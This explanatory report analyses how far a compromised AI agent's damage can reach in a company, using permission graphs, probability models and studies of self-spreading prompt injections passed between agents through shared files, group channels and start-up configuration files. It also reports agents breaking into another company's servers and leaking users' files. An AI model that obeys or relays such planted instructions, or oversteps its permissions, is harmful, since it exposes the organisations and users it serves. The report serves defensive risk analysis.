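Only part of a ransomware attack runs at machine speed. People usually direct the search for valuable systems, which takes hours or days, and software does the encrypting at the end. An agent can work at full speed from its first harmful action because its connectors are already in place. The sales agent in the earlier example could delete its 2,000 files in about 18 seconds, before the fastest attacker CrowdStrike observed would have moved beyond the first machine.

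Agents are not necessarily faster than ordinary criminals at breaking into systems. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took up to 13 hours to get from one server process to administrator-level access across several clusters. Criminals typically make their first attempt on a company's directory within 3.4 hours. The measures differ, since a first attempt may fail, but they suggest that an agent's speed advantage is greatest where it already has permission.

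#### Redirection by text

Prompt injection has a human counterpart in phishing, and one of Sophos's cases shows how far that can go in a shared workspace.

The attacker used an outside Dropbox account in a trusted colleague's name to share a PDF with several employees. The PDF linked to a fake login page, where some employees entered their passwords. They also approved the login request that followed, which gave the attacker access to their Microsoft 365 accounts. The attacker put the same PDF in one victim's SharePoint and sent it around from the victim's real email address. More employees were deceived, and the attacker set up rules in their inboxes to hide emails that might have exposed the scheme.

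Nearly a week later, a third wave went out from another employee's account. The attacker needed no new login approvals because the company had been slow to reset credentials and a stolen session was still valid. Responders stopped the attack before it did much harm, but it had affected more than a fifth of the company's employees, though they may not all have given up their passwords.

Each step depended on a person opening a file, believing it and typing in a password. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction can skip all of that. It may act as soon as it reads the file, and may read every file in a folder within minutes. But a well-defended agent may ignore an instruction that would have fooled a tired employee, so the share of staff affected in this case can't be used to predict how agents would fare.

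#### Many copies with the same weakness

Careless employees mostly make mistakes separately, but copies of an agent may all make the same one. Suppose a firm runs 50 agents, and each has a 2% chance of obeying a particular hidden instruction. On average, one agent obeys it. If the agents fail independently, the chance that ten or more obey is about 1 in 20 million. If they all run the same model with the same settings and read the same text, they may all obey or all ignore the instruction, in which case the chance is close to 2%.

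Real agents fall between these extremes, because they work on different tasks and a model doesn't always respond the same way. The average number of failures is the same at both extremes, so a firm that looks only at averages will miss the risk of a very large incident.

Ransomware gangs exploit shared weaknesses too. In the 52 cases where Sophos could confirm which software flaw the attackers had used, about two-thirds involved a single flaw in SonicWall's firewall software. Agents can share a vulnerability to a particular way of phrasing an instruction, and there may be no patch for it. CrowdStrike reports that attackers have already injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organisations.

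### Which figures carry over?

None of the main figures carries over unchanged. The table shows how each would distort an estimate for an agent.

| Figure | Why an agent differs | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| 29 minutes to reach a second system | Its connectors may already reach other services | Understates early damage |
| Three days to detection | A leak or altered file may never announce itself, though a user watching the agent may notice at once | Too short for hidden harm, too long for visible errors |
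| 67 days to contain an insider | It works much faster than a person, but is easier to switch off | Understates speed, often overstates duration |
| 56% of attacks reach encryption | It may finish before defenders can respond | Understates the chance of completed damage |
| 66% of victims with encrypted data use backups | Backups can't reverse a leak, and nobody may know which files have changed | Overstates recovery |

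The insider figure, 67 days to containment, is the easiest to misuse. An employee who secretly copies 20 files a day for 67 days takes 1,340 files. The sales agent, at the 300 files a minute assumed earlier, would read that many in under five minutes. Combining the agent's speed with the insider's containment time doesn't work either. At 60 edits a minute, the agent could make about 5.8 million edits in 67 days, but it can edit only 2,000 files in the workspace, so the bound from the first part reduces to E, everything within reach.

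The 67-day figure is more useful for a slow leak, in which an agent occasionally adds a little confidential text to an outgoing message. An agent like that resembles the North Korean workers more than a ransomware gang, and 122 days would be a reasonable value to try for T.

Breakout time is more useful as a warning about response times. In 29 minutes, the sales agent could alter 1,740 of its 2,000 files, so a security team just fast enough to stop the average criminal from reaching a second machine would be too late to save most of the files.

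These statistics also mostly cover 2025. Sophos's responders confirmed only one case that year in which an attacker used generative AI, to make a deepfake video. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents were breaking into another company's servers by themselves. Criminals with similar tools would probably move faster than the 2025 averages, leaving defenders less time.

The method behind Verizon's attack graphs carries over best to agents. A company can trace how one permission leads to another whether the account belongs to a person or an agent, but for an agent, the company also has to include the other agents that account can message.

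### Do agents only inherit old access problems?

A sceptic could object that agents add little risk of their own. If an agent can open the payroll file, someone gave it or its user too much access, and the same mistake would have let a dishonest employee open the file. There is good evidence that companies had this problem long before they had agents. Verizon found that fixing half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions in suppliers' cloud systems took almost eight months. The token used to wipe PocketOS's database would have let a badly written script do the same damage.

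The objection is largely right about E. An agent with an employee's permissions can initially reach roughly what the employee can, and removing unnecessary access protects the company from both.

But excessive permissions did less harm when only people used them. An employee opening 100 files a day would need 200 working days to open the 20,000 files that the sales agent can open in a little over an hour. Many companies have probably tolerated broad access because nobody had the time or a reason to use most of it.

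A thief with a stolen token can act quickly too, by running a script, as the Drift attackers did. But the thief has to get the token first, whereas someone attacking through an agent may only need to send an email that the agent will read. An agent can also do damage by mistake, without any attacker. Permissions that were safe enough when only an employee could use them may therefore be too broad for an agent, because anyone who can put text in front of it has some chance of using them too.

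## How can an agent's reach be calculated?

One permission can lead to another, so a list of what an agent may open understates its reach. Anthropic's incident agent had no access to code, but it could message an agent that did. A company can account for these indirect routes by drawing its agents and their permissions as a graph and following the links outward, as Verizon did for ordinary accounts. The number of items reached this way is E, an input to the bound min(E, r × T).

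### Drawing the permission graph

A permission graph has nodes for agents, people, folders, tokens and databases, and links for permissions such as "can read", "can write" and "can act as". Each agent needs its own node, as in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), because its permissions may differ from those of the person using it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds delegation links from a user to an agent and from that agent to its sub-agents. Following these links from one person leads to every agent that works on that person's authority.

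Links also need a direction, and the direction of a read link depends on the harm. An agent that reads a folder can leak its contents, and an instruction planted in the folder can mislead the agent.

| Permission | Possible harm | Direction of spread |
|---|---|---|
| Sales agent can write to a folder | It plants false or malicious text | Sales agent → folder |
| Engineering agent can read the folder | It follows a planted instruction | Folder → engineering agent |
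| Engineering agent can read the folder | It leaks the files | Engineering agent → folder |
| Sales agent can act as its builder | It uses the builder's access | Sales agent → builder's permissions |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping two graphs, one showing who has given authority to whom and one showing where information came from and where it can go. A tool belongs in both, because an agent needs authority to call it and the text it returns may contain an injected instruction.

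The "can act as" links are easy to miss. Shamir (2026), in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, describes the confused deputy problem in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents, where an agent can connect to other services with its builder's credentials. If the builder lets people use the agent without signing in, even an outsider with its URL can use the builder's access through it. Shamir's employer, SpecterOps, sells software that maps these links. The software includes an "acts as" link only after confirming it, and omits several kinds of relationship it can't yet check, so its graphs may understate an agent's reach.

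Missing nodes cause the same problem. In *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!*, Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents read-only access to a company's Amazon cloud accounts and asked them 28 security questions, including which roles could read the company's storage buckets. Claude Code sampled 40 of about 5,000 buckets and answered that no bucket had an access policy of its own. But 65 had policies that granted everyone read access, though other settings may have blocked some of it.

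The two agents scored 28% and 29% on the four questions about blast radius, while a product from Sola Security, the researchers' employer, scored 60%. Each score is the system's share of the three systems' combined findings, weighted by importance, so it doesn't account for anything all three may have missed.

### Plain reachability

The simplest calculation starts at the compromised agent, follows every link and counts the nodes it arrives at. *MemSentry* (2026), a framework for detecting false memories planted in agents, uses this count for its "attack radius":

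attack radius = nodes reached ÷ all nodes

The count can be large even when each permission looks reasonable. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) mapped an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. An attacker who takes over one machine can use the account of anyone logged in to it, move to every machine that person administers, and repeat. From almost any machine, the attacker could take over many others.

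Plain reachability overstates the risk because it treats every link as certain to work. *Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks using attack graphs* (Homer, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) notes that attack graphs show what is possible but not what is likely. A route of five links that each work one time in ten succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, but plain reachability counts the node at its end as much as the agent's own folder. If every agent in a workspace reads and writes to the same channel, the calculated reach may be close to 100% for all of them, which doesn't help a company decide which agent to restrict first.

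It is still useful as a worst case, but only for the links someone has listed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used flaws that would not have been on anyone's graph.

### Adding probabilities

In *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation*, Tyagi and Murugesan (2025) weight each link by how easily an attacker can use it. Both work for ColorTokens, which sells network segmentation, and present their method as a way to evaluate segmentation.

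One method starts with an adjacency matrix, A, which has a row and a column for every machine. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if machine i can connect to a service running on machine j, and 0 if it can't.

A second matrix, W, contains the pivot probabilities, the chance that an attacker on machine i can use the connection to take over machine j. In their examples, remote desktop gets 0.9 because it lets the attacker operate the other machine directly, and a database port gets 0.2. If a link offers several services, they combine the chances with a formula called the noisy-OR, which gives the probability that at least one of several independent attempts succeeds:

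1 − (1 − w₁) × (1 − w₂) × …

A link with both remote desktop and a database port would therefore get 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92.

A third matrix, P, gives the chance that an attacker who starts at machine i takes over machine j within K hops. For one hop, P₁ is A with ones on the diagonal, because the starting machine is already compromised. This makes the first hop certain, whatever its pivot probability. Each further hop then extends the routes by one link:

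Pₖ₊₁ = Pₖ ⊕ (Pₖ ⊗ W)

The ⊗ step multiplies the probability of having reached each intermediate machine by the probability of pivoting from that machine to the target, then combines the products using the noisy-OR. The ⊕ step combines the result with the previous matrix, also using the noisy-OR.

The Blast-Radius Estimate is the mean of all entries in the final matrix, written as a percentage. It is meant to represent the share of the network an attacker can expect to take over, averaged over every possible starting machine.

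#### The published examples

The first example has a web server, an application server and a database. The two servers can connect to each other, but only the application server can connect to the database, with a pivot probability of 0.3. Within two hops, the nine entries add up to 6.3, so the estimate is their average, 70%. Tyagi and Murugesan attribute the high figure to the 0.9 link from the application server to the web server, but replacing 0.9 with 0.1 would still give 70% because the first hop is certain.

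In the second example, a workstation can connect by remote desktop to a domain controller, the server that manages a company's accounts. It can also reach a database through a web server. Tyagi and Murugesan put the chance of reaching the domain controller at 0.9 and the database at about 0.02. Under their own first-hop rule, the values should be 1 and 0.2. Their main point, that remote desktop is the more dangerous link, still holds, but it is five times as dangerous rather than 45.

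The paper also reports that removing links like this one lowered the estimate most across real company networks, but it gives no figures for those networks.

### A check on four nodes

Suppose the sales agent from the earlier example can always write to a shared folder. An engineering agent reads the folder and has a 0.5 chance of following an instruction planted there. If it does, it has a 0.8 chance of getting into the customer database. These numbers are illustrative.

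The chance that the attack reaches the engineering agent is 0.5, and the chance that it reaches the database is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Including the sales agent itself, the expected reach is

1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 2.9 of 4 nodes

Plain reachability gives 4.

The published calculation gives 0.5 for the engineering agent at K = 2, which is correct. At K = 3, it counts the same link from the folder to the engineering agent again and combines the two 0.5 results as if they were separate attempts, which raises the value to 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Tyagi and Murugesan also give an upper limit for each entry, the sum of the probabilities of all the routes to it. There is only one route here, so the limit is 0.5. Their three-machine example has the same fault. At three hops, the calculated chance of getting from the web server to the database rises from 0.3 to 0.51, although the limit is 0.3.

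Starting each round from the first-hop matrix, instead of adding to the previous result, fixes this:

Pₖ₊₁ = P₁ ⊕ (Pₖ ⊗ W)

| K | Engineering agent, published | Database, published | Expected nodes, published | Expected nodes, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 3.15 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 3.64 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 3.87 | 2.9 |

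If the published version runs for long enough, the value of every node with a working route to it approaches 1. Tyagi and Murugesan suggest stopping either at a chosen K or when the values settle. By the time they settle, the probabilities no longer affect the result, which again shows only whether each node can be reached.

An attacker's ability to try more than once doesn't justify the higher figures. An engineering agent that reads the folder every morning gives the attacker a second chance, but K is the number of hops, not attempts, and an agent that ignored an instruction on Monday will probably ignore it on Tuesday too.

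Even after the repair, the Blast-Radius Estimate averages the reach from all four starting points, including the database, which leads nowhere in this chain. The estimate is 54%, which is lower than the sales agent's own expected reach of 2.9 ÷ 4, or 72.5%. The first-hop rule inflates the 54%, because it gives an attacker who starts in the folder a 100% chance of misleading the engineering agent. Using the 0.5 and 0.8 probabilities for every starting point lowers the estimate to 47.5%.

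#### Loops

The repaired calculation is exact for a chain but not for a graph with loops. Suppose the engineering agent also reads notes in the customer database and has a 0.5 chance of following an instruction there. This doesn't help an attacker who starts from the sales agent, because the only way into the database is through the engineering agent. But the calculation raises the engineering agent's value from 0.5 to 0.625.

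Homer and colleagues avoid this by tracing only routes that never visit the same node twice. *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2020) similarly prevents a node from contributing more than once to the same route, but keeps all its links because other routes may need them.

A simulation is easier to build. For each link, the company draws a random number to decide whether the link works, then counts the nodes the attack can reach, and repeats this thousands of times. Loops cause no trouble because each node counts only once. In the original chain, the attack would stop at the folder 50% of the time, stop at the engineering agent 10% of the time, and reach the database 40% of the time. The average is still 2.9 nodes, but most runs reach either two or four.

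### When one credential opens several routes

These calculations assume that links succeed or fail independently. If several routes to a target share a step, that assumption overstates the risk. In an example from Homer and colleagues, an attacker must complete one step that works half the time, and can then try any of five others, each with the same odds. The chance of success is 0.48, but treating the five routes as independent gives 0.76.

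Multiplying the chances of each step underestimates an attacker's chance of success when the same weakness appears twice along a single route. If an attacker has a 0.6 chance of exploiting a flaw and needs to exploit it on two machines in turn, multiplying gives 0.36. The true chance is close to 0.6, because success on the first machine makes success on the second almost certain. Agents that run the same model can also share a weakness.

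Tyagi and Murugesan acknowledge that a single stolen credential can break the independence assumption. For such cases they suggest counting only the most probable route, which they call a conservative bound. But this is a lower bound on the attacker's chances, so a company that uses it to plan for damage may underestimate the risk.

Homer and colleagues solve this better by adding a node for the shared cause. If the cause is a stolen token, the link leading to the token is uncertain, and the links from the token to everything it opens are certain. Shamir describes a real example in Entra, Microsoft's identity service, where companies can create many agent accounts from one "blueprint". An attacker who compromises the blueprint may be able to sign in as every agent made from it.

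Homer and colleagues examined servers in a department at Kansas State University. One server had 67 known flaws, 62 of them in the Firefox browser, and another had only four, but their risk scores were close, at 0.99 and 0.89. When the researchers added an extra node to group flaws in the same application, the scores became 0.98 and 0.73, which fitted experienced administrators' judgement better.

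### Where do the probabilities come from?

The administrator at Kansas State still did not treat those servers as urgent, because most of the flaws were in programs that people rarely opened on a server. The calculation used a 0.8 chance that someone would open them. Homer and colleagues concede that accurate probabilities are virtually impossible to obtain. They converted public ratings of how hard each flaw is to exploit into probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 or 0.2.

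A link that passes through a language model is even harder to rate, because its probability depends on what the model has just read. Shi and colleagues argue that no general procedure can decide in advance whether an arbitrary agent will stay within its permissions on every input. Experiments on how agents mislead one another can still provide some estimates. An average from these experiments may be too low for a real attack, since an attacker can choose the wording that works best.

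A company can at least find out which guesses most affect the estimate. In the four-node chain, raising the engineering agent's chance of being misled from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the expected reach from 2.2 nodes to 3.6. Raising the database link's probability over the same range increases it only from 2.55 to 2.95. The link nearer the sales agent is more useful to measure because everything beyond it depends on it.

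Rankings are sensitive to these guesses too. Sathanur and Haglin (2016), in *A Novel Centrality Measure for Network-wide Cyber Vulnerability Assessment*, ranked the 1,000 machines in a random network by how much damage each could spread. They then varied each machine's assumed susceptibility to direct attack by 10% or 20%, in 1,000 trials. Even the 10% changes noticeably reordered the top 100. A company's list of its riskiest agents should therefore give a range for each one, particularly if the company plans to restrict only the first few.

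Nodes also differ in value, and Homer and colleagues suggest multiplying each node's probability by the cost of losing it. Suppose harm to the folder would cost $20,000, harm to the engineering agent's code $100,000, and harm to the customer database $2 million. The expected loss is $20,000 + $50,000 + $800,000 = $870,000. The database accounts for only 14% of the 2.9 expected nodes but 92% of the expected loss. Replacing the dollar amounts with the number of files or records at each node gives the expected value of E, and counting the files or records at every reachable node, regardless of probability, gives its maximum.

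### Permissions spread over several agents

Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. An agent that requests payments and an agent that approves them may each be safe, unless the requesting agent can influence the approving one. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to find such combinations. Least privilege limits each identity to the permissions its work needs. Parisel's "least autonomy" also accounts for the permissions of every agent that an agent can influence.

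The theory begins with the distance between two actions in the company's structure. Resources sit on a tree, with the whole company at the root, divisions below it, then departments and teams. If D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both resources, counting the root as 0, the distance between them is

d = F ÷ 2^(2D + 1)

F is a factor from 1 to 2 set by the more sensitive of the two resources. Resources in different divisions share only the root, so the distance between them is 0.5 to 1. Each further level that two resources share divides the distance by four. If both actions concern the same resource, the distance is zero.

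Parisel calls this distance a "compositional blast radius", but it measures separation, not harm. Reading a database and deleting it are zero apart.

The next step is to link each agent to the agents it can influence, which are those that read something it can write to. If two agents can message each other directly, the theory assumes influence in both directions. A link is kept only if the permissions it brings together are at least a chosen distance, θ, apart. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything it can do itself, plus everything the agents it can reach through these links can do.

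A system has to meet three conditions. No two actions within an agent's effective autonomy may be farther apart than a set budget. The company must have explicitly allowed every link. Finally, the system must not allow what Parisel calls collusion, which doesn't require intent. Collusion covers an agent that can influence whoever approves its access, an approver that can influence the agent whose access it controls, and reach into areas that company policy keeps apart.

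In one of Parisel's examples, one agent requests access to a restricted item and another decides whether to release it. The requesting agent writes evidence to a queue that the deciding agent reads. The company has allowed this link, and the agents' permissions are about 0.22 apart, within the budget of 0.5. The pair still fails because the requesting agent can influence the decision about its own access.

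In the four-node chain, the shared folder would link the sales agent to the engineering agent. If the folder and the customer database belong to different divisions, they are at least 0.5 apart, so the link would exceed the θ of about 0.22 that Parisel uses. The database would then count towards the sales agent's effective autonomy, but a review of each agent's own permissions would miss this because the sales agent has no permission to open the database.

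The theory uses no probabilities, so it can overstate risk as plain reachability does. It can also miss a route. Suppose a billing agent writes to a finance folder. A reporting agent reads that folder and writes to an engineering folder, which a deployment agent reads. If these are their only permissions, each link connects a write and a read in the same folder. The distance between them is zero, so both links drop out of the graph. If finance and engineering are departments of one division, the reporting agent's own permissions are at most 0.25 apart, which is within the budget. The system passes, even though an instruction planted by the billing agent could reach the deployment agent. Setting θ to zero would keep both links, but the company would then have to review every link between its agents.

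Parisel presents the theory as a static screen that picks out arrangements for people to review. The screen doesn't model time, conditional approvals or delays in revoking access, and a warning doesn't show that one agent has influenced another. Parisel leaves the question of how often the warnings are right for future work. The screen doesn't enforce anything while agents are running, so limiting the authority that one agent passes to another requires a separate control.

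## How does a compromise pass from one agent to another?

Limiting one agent's permissions does not limit what other agents do with its work. The sales agent in the four-node chain cannot open the customer database, but an instruction it plants in the shared folder can lead the engineering agent to open it. Each agent stays within its own permissions, and the access log shows only an engineering agent using a database it is allowed to access.

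*When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on systems with several agents, calls the spread of a compromise between agents a transitive authorization failure. In its main example, text from outside passes through honest specialist agents until it reaches one that can send email or run code. Each handoff looks valid to the agent that receives it, but by the last handoff nothing in the request shows that it came from outside.

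Stored text can also gain influence over time without anyone changing a permission. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes permission to store text from the text's authority to affect a later action. A supplier's note may be harmless when an agent reads it once. It becomes riskier if the agent saves it to memory, and riskier still if the agent turns it into a rule for future work.

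A compromise may also spread through a channel that nobody planned, such as the package store that OpenAI's agents used as a message board in the July 2026 incident.

### Spread through ordinary files

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tests how far an instruction can travel between agents that cannot message one another. The researchers simulated 36 workplaces and households, covering settings such as customer support, healthcare operations and social gatherings. Each had 3 to 12 people, and each person had an assistant with its own files and memory. The assistants acted only when their user asked them to read, write or edit a file, so information moved between them only when people shared files.

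The researchers planted a hidden instruction in one file. If the attack works, the first assistant reads the file and saves to its memory both the attacker's goal and an instruction to pass it on. When its user later asks for an unrelated document, the assistant includes both in the text. A colleague receives the document and asks a second assistant to read it, and the cycle repeats. The attack stops spreading if an assistant doesn't save the instruction or leaves it out of what it writes.

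The goals ranged from a false belief that the user prefers Coca-Cola to repeatedly running software chosen by the attacker.

In the main experiments, the attacker also ran an outside server. Compromised assistants sent their new files to this server, which sent the files back with a fresh copy of the full attack text, so an assistant had to remember only a short version. The assistants ran in OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal agents, and all assistants in a simulation used the same model. The researchers ran each simulation twice per model.

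| Model | Assistants that saved the goal | Assistants that also kept enough to pass it on | Runs with a chain of at least two assistants | Runs with a chain of at least four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 93% | 76% |

The planted file compromised at least one assistant in 78% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. Assistants that later read a contaminated file also usually adopted the goal, at rates from 69% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 100% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

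The models differed more in how often compromised assistants repeated the goal in new files. Assistants using GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeated it in about 85% of their new files. The rate was about half that for the other two models, which left fewer contaminated files for others to read. Forgetting had little effect, with no measurable loss of the goal from memory over 15 time steps.

Many chains stopped only because the simulation ended. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that 85% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro chains would still be active at the seventh assistant. With GPT-5.6 Luna, they estimate that the number of active chains would fall by about half every two steps.

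Harmful goals spread less than the original mixture, which was mostly harmless preferences or false beliefs. When every goal involved something like leaking data or weakening a security control, the share of assistants that adopted the goal fell from 38% to 27% for GPT-5.6 Luna, but only from 98% to 91% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

As the attack spread, between 96% and 100% of compromised assistants also sent at least one of their users' files to the attacker's server.

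#### Busier workplaces were not worse

The simulations had six levels of workload. Each assistant received an average of 1.2 files from others at the lightest level and 4.6 at the heaviest. The percentage of assistants compromised showed no clear trend as file sharing increased. It stayed between 61% and 73% and was lowest at the heaviest workload.

The busiest simulations were also the largest and longest, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of workload. For GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6, the share of assistants compromised ranged from none to all within a single workload level. Where particular files went seems to have mattered more than how much the assistants shared in total, so a company can't judge its exposure just by counting the files its agents exchange.

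#### Thirty assistants and eight steps

The researchers also built three larger environments with 30 assistants each, up to 60 time steps and three planted files. The attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 77% to 97% of those on Kimi-K2.6, and 90% to 100% of those on the other two models. The longest chains passed through eight assistants.

Across all the large runs, the most prolific 20% of compromised assistants caused 69% of the transmissions, while 53% passed the attack to nobody. For each of the three that spread it furthest, more assistants read its files than any other assistant's in that run.

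A file could compromise assistants long after it was written. In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, a file written at step 5 directly compromised 14 assistants over the next 41 steps. Including the assistants that those 14 went on to compromise, the file accounted for 22 of the run's 30 cases. Clearing an assistant's memory would not have stopped the spread, because the assistant could pick up the instruction again from the next contaminated file it read.

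#### Without the outside server

A company can block the server with egress control, which restricts where an agent's environment may send data. The attack can then spread only if each assistant retains the instruction and reproduces it on its own.

The researchers tested this version on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in 30 of the simulated settings. A single planted file compromised 21% of the assistants that could pass the attack on. The attack reached a second assistant in 30% of runs, a third in 12% and a fourth in 5%.

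Most of the loss came from assistants leaving the instruction out of their files. They omitted it from 32% of files at the first step and about 65% at the next two. When they included it, the wording usually survived. Chains reached a second assistant in 50% of runs in healthcare operations but only 10% in personal productivity. The researchers attribute this difference to the structured briefings that healthcare staff hand to one another, where the instruction fits naturally.

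DeepSeek-V4-Flash was not one of the four models in the main experiments, so removing the server may not account for all of the difference between 21% and the figures in the table. The 21% may also be low for this model, because the researchers searched only modestly for effective wording.

#### Stronger models cost more to attack

The search for wording that would spread through GPT-OSS-120B took 109 test runs and $1.71 in model fees. The same search on GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 runs and $198.58. The researchers stopped the search on a fifth model, Grok 4.6, after 571 runs, when about 20% of chains were reaching a second assistant.

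The researchers conclude that stronger models make this attack more expensive but don't prevent it. The results for GPT-5.6 Luna support that conclusion, since the search took well over a thousand runs to begin succeeding against it. The results for Grok 4.6 are inconclusive, and the researchers did not test the strongest models available. Still, $200 is little for an attacker to spend to get a company's customer records.

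### Group messages and start-up files

A compromise can pass more directly between agents that can message one another. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a compromised OpenClaw agent try to persuade others in a group channel to change their own configuration files, which OpenClaw loads every time an agent starts. An attempt counted as successful only if the targeted agent kept the change, carried out the harmful instruction after a restart and passed it on.

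This happened in 63% of 2,250 trials, and the rate ranged from 40% to 84% across five models. A compromised agent could make up to three attempts on each target, and repeated attempts helped. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate rose from 54% after the first attempt to 78% after all attempts.

Once the change was in the configuration file, it stayed there. In a separate set of 90 trials, it survived five restarts every time, and no agent removed it.

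The instruction travelled furthest when agents did not have to rewrite it. Out of a maximum of five hops, chains averaged 4.8 when agents recommended a ready-made add-on containing the instruction and 4.1 when they shared a link to a fixed web page. The average fell to 3.0 when each agent had to write the instruction out again, because the wording grew vaguer and less authoritative. The outside server in *Share-Borne AI Virus* avoids this problem by supplying a fresh copy at each step.

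Zhang and colleagues also found that an agent can spread the instruction without doing any visible harm. When they blocked agents from running the harmful commands, the agents still passed the instruction on in 70% of trials, compared with 76% without the block. A company that looks only for damage would miss these agents.

#### Where the agent stores the instruction

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the storage location matters. In one experiment, two agents exchanged messages, then forgot the conversation except for what they had saved in files. Each newly compromised agent then met clean ones.

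Agents that saved the instruction in the file they load at every start passed it on in 55% of later meetings, compared with 17% for agents that saved it in another file. In most of the meetings where an agent in the second group didn't pass the instruction on, it never raised the subject, because the instruction was no longer in its context. Write access to a start-up file is therefore more dangerous than write access to ordinary notes.

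The same experiment gives a threshold for spread. If a compromised agent passes on the instruction in a fraction p of its meetings, the instruction tends to spread when each compromised agent meets more than 1/p clean agents. The threshold is about 1.8 agents when p is 55% and about 5.9 when p is 17%.

Newer or more capable models were not always less susceptible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic makes both Claude models and employs two of the four researchers.

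#### Why the experiments disagree about warnings and work

*Mind Viruses* found that a short warning in the start-up file about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune to them. Written rules worked much less well for Zhang and colleagues. Their strictest version told agents never to change their own files because of instructions in a message, web page or add-on, and it reduced the attack's success only from 65% to 37%. The two teams used different models and attacks, and one of Zhang's routes was through an add-on's installation steps, which look less suspicious than a stranger's appeal. A warning is easy to add, but its success against one route doesn't show that it will work against another.

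How ordinary work affects the spread of an instruction also depends on the route it takes. In *Mind Viruses*, agents with coding tasks spread the instruction less, often because the task distracted them from mentioning it. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the agents' task was to write documents, and the instruction spread inside those documents. An office agent that mainly produces files for colleagues is closer to the second case.

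### Has this happened outside the laboratory?

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, offers a way to keep experiments and real events apart. The paper analyses a scenario named after the fictional "Order 66", in which a signal turns a trusted army against the people it protects. In the AI version, many agents carry a hidden instruction that a later message activates. Matsuoka grades the evidence for each step:

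| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A | A controlled experiment demonstrates the attack |
| B | A real product or released model behaves in a risky way, without proof of malice or widespread effects |
| C | Investigators confirm a malicious product or a real compromise outside a laboratory |
| D | Someone proposes the attack without a reproducible observation |

Grades for separate steps can't be combined to grade a whole attack. If one real incident involved a poisoned add-on and another involved deleted backups, each is grade C evidence for its own step. An attack that combines the two steps gets a C only after someone observes the whole sequence.

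The three sets of spreading experiments are grade A on this scale. *AgentWorm* used an unmodified version of OpenClaw but ran the agents on an isolated test network.

There is much less evidence from outside laboratories. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts at self-spreading messages but no evidence that any had spread very successfully. Their own attacks that relied on posts alone also failed in a simulated social network. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 Moltbook posts containing prompt injections within 72 hours, but this doesn't measure how many agents obeyed them. It also cites an OpenAI report that self-copying injections emerged while the company was training its models against attacks, with no observed effect outside simulated tools.

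OpenAI's July 2026 incident is grade C evidence that shared storage can help a real attack grow. But the agents were helping each other on a test, and the published accounts don't describe a planted instruction copying itself from one deceived agent to the next.

Matsuoka found no public case of the complete Order 66 sequence up to 5 August 2026. Besides spread, that sequence requires a dormant instruction, a later trigger, destructive permissions and failed recovery, so its absence is only weak evidence about simpler kinds of spread. But none of these works documents a self-copying instruction spreading through a real company's agents.

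### When does the spread stop by itself?

In epidemiology, the reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. For agents, R is the average number of other agents each compromised agent compromises.

If R stays below 1, each round of spread is smaller than the last on average. Starting from one compromised agent, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

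At R = 0.5, the expected total is 2 compromised agents, including the first. At R = 0.8 it is 5, and at R = 0.9 it is 10. A small reduction in R therefore matters most when R is just below 1.

The formula no longer applies when R is above 1. The spread may then continue until few exposed agents remain, although it can still die out early by chance. Suppose one agent in ten passes the problem to 15 others and the rest pass it to nobody. R is 1.5, but nine outbreaks in ten would end with the first agent, while the tenth would begin with 15 new cases. Spread was also uneven in the 30-assistant environments.

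#### Spread between departments

A company can also underestimate R by measuring each group of agents separately. Matsuoka gives an invented example with networked agents and more isolated ones. Each compromised networked agent passes the compromise to an average of 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones. Each compromised isolated agent passes it to an average of 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 other isolated ones.

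Within each group, R is below 1. For the whole system, it is

R = [(a + d) + √((a − d)² + 4bc)] ÷ 2

where a and d are the rates within the two groups, and b and c are the rates between them. With these numbers, R is 1.092, so the spread tends to grow. The risk is visible without the formula if the company counts every recipient, because each networked agent passes the problem to 1.15 others in total.

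In Matsuoka's controlled version, the company isolates messages, checks imported files and removes compromised agents sooner. This lowers the rates within the groups to 0.35 and 0.12, and the rates between them to 0.08 and 0.10. R falls to 0.381, and an outbreak that starts with one networked agent would reach an average of 1.7 agents.

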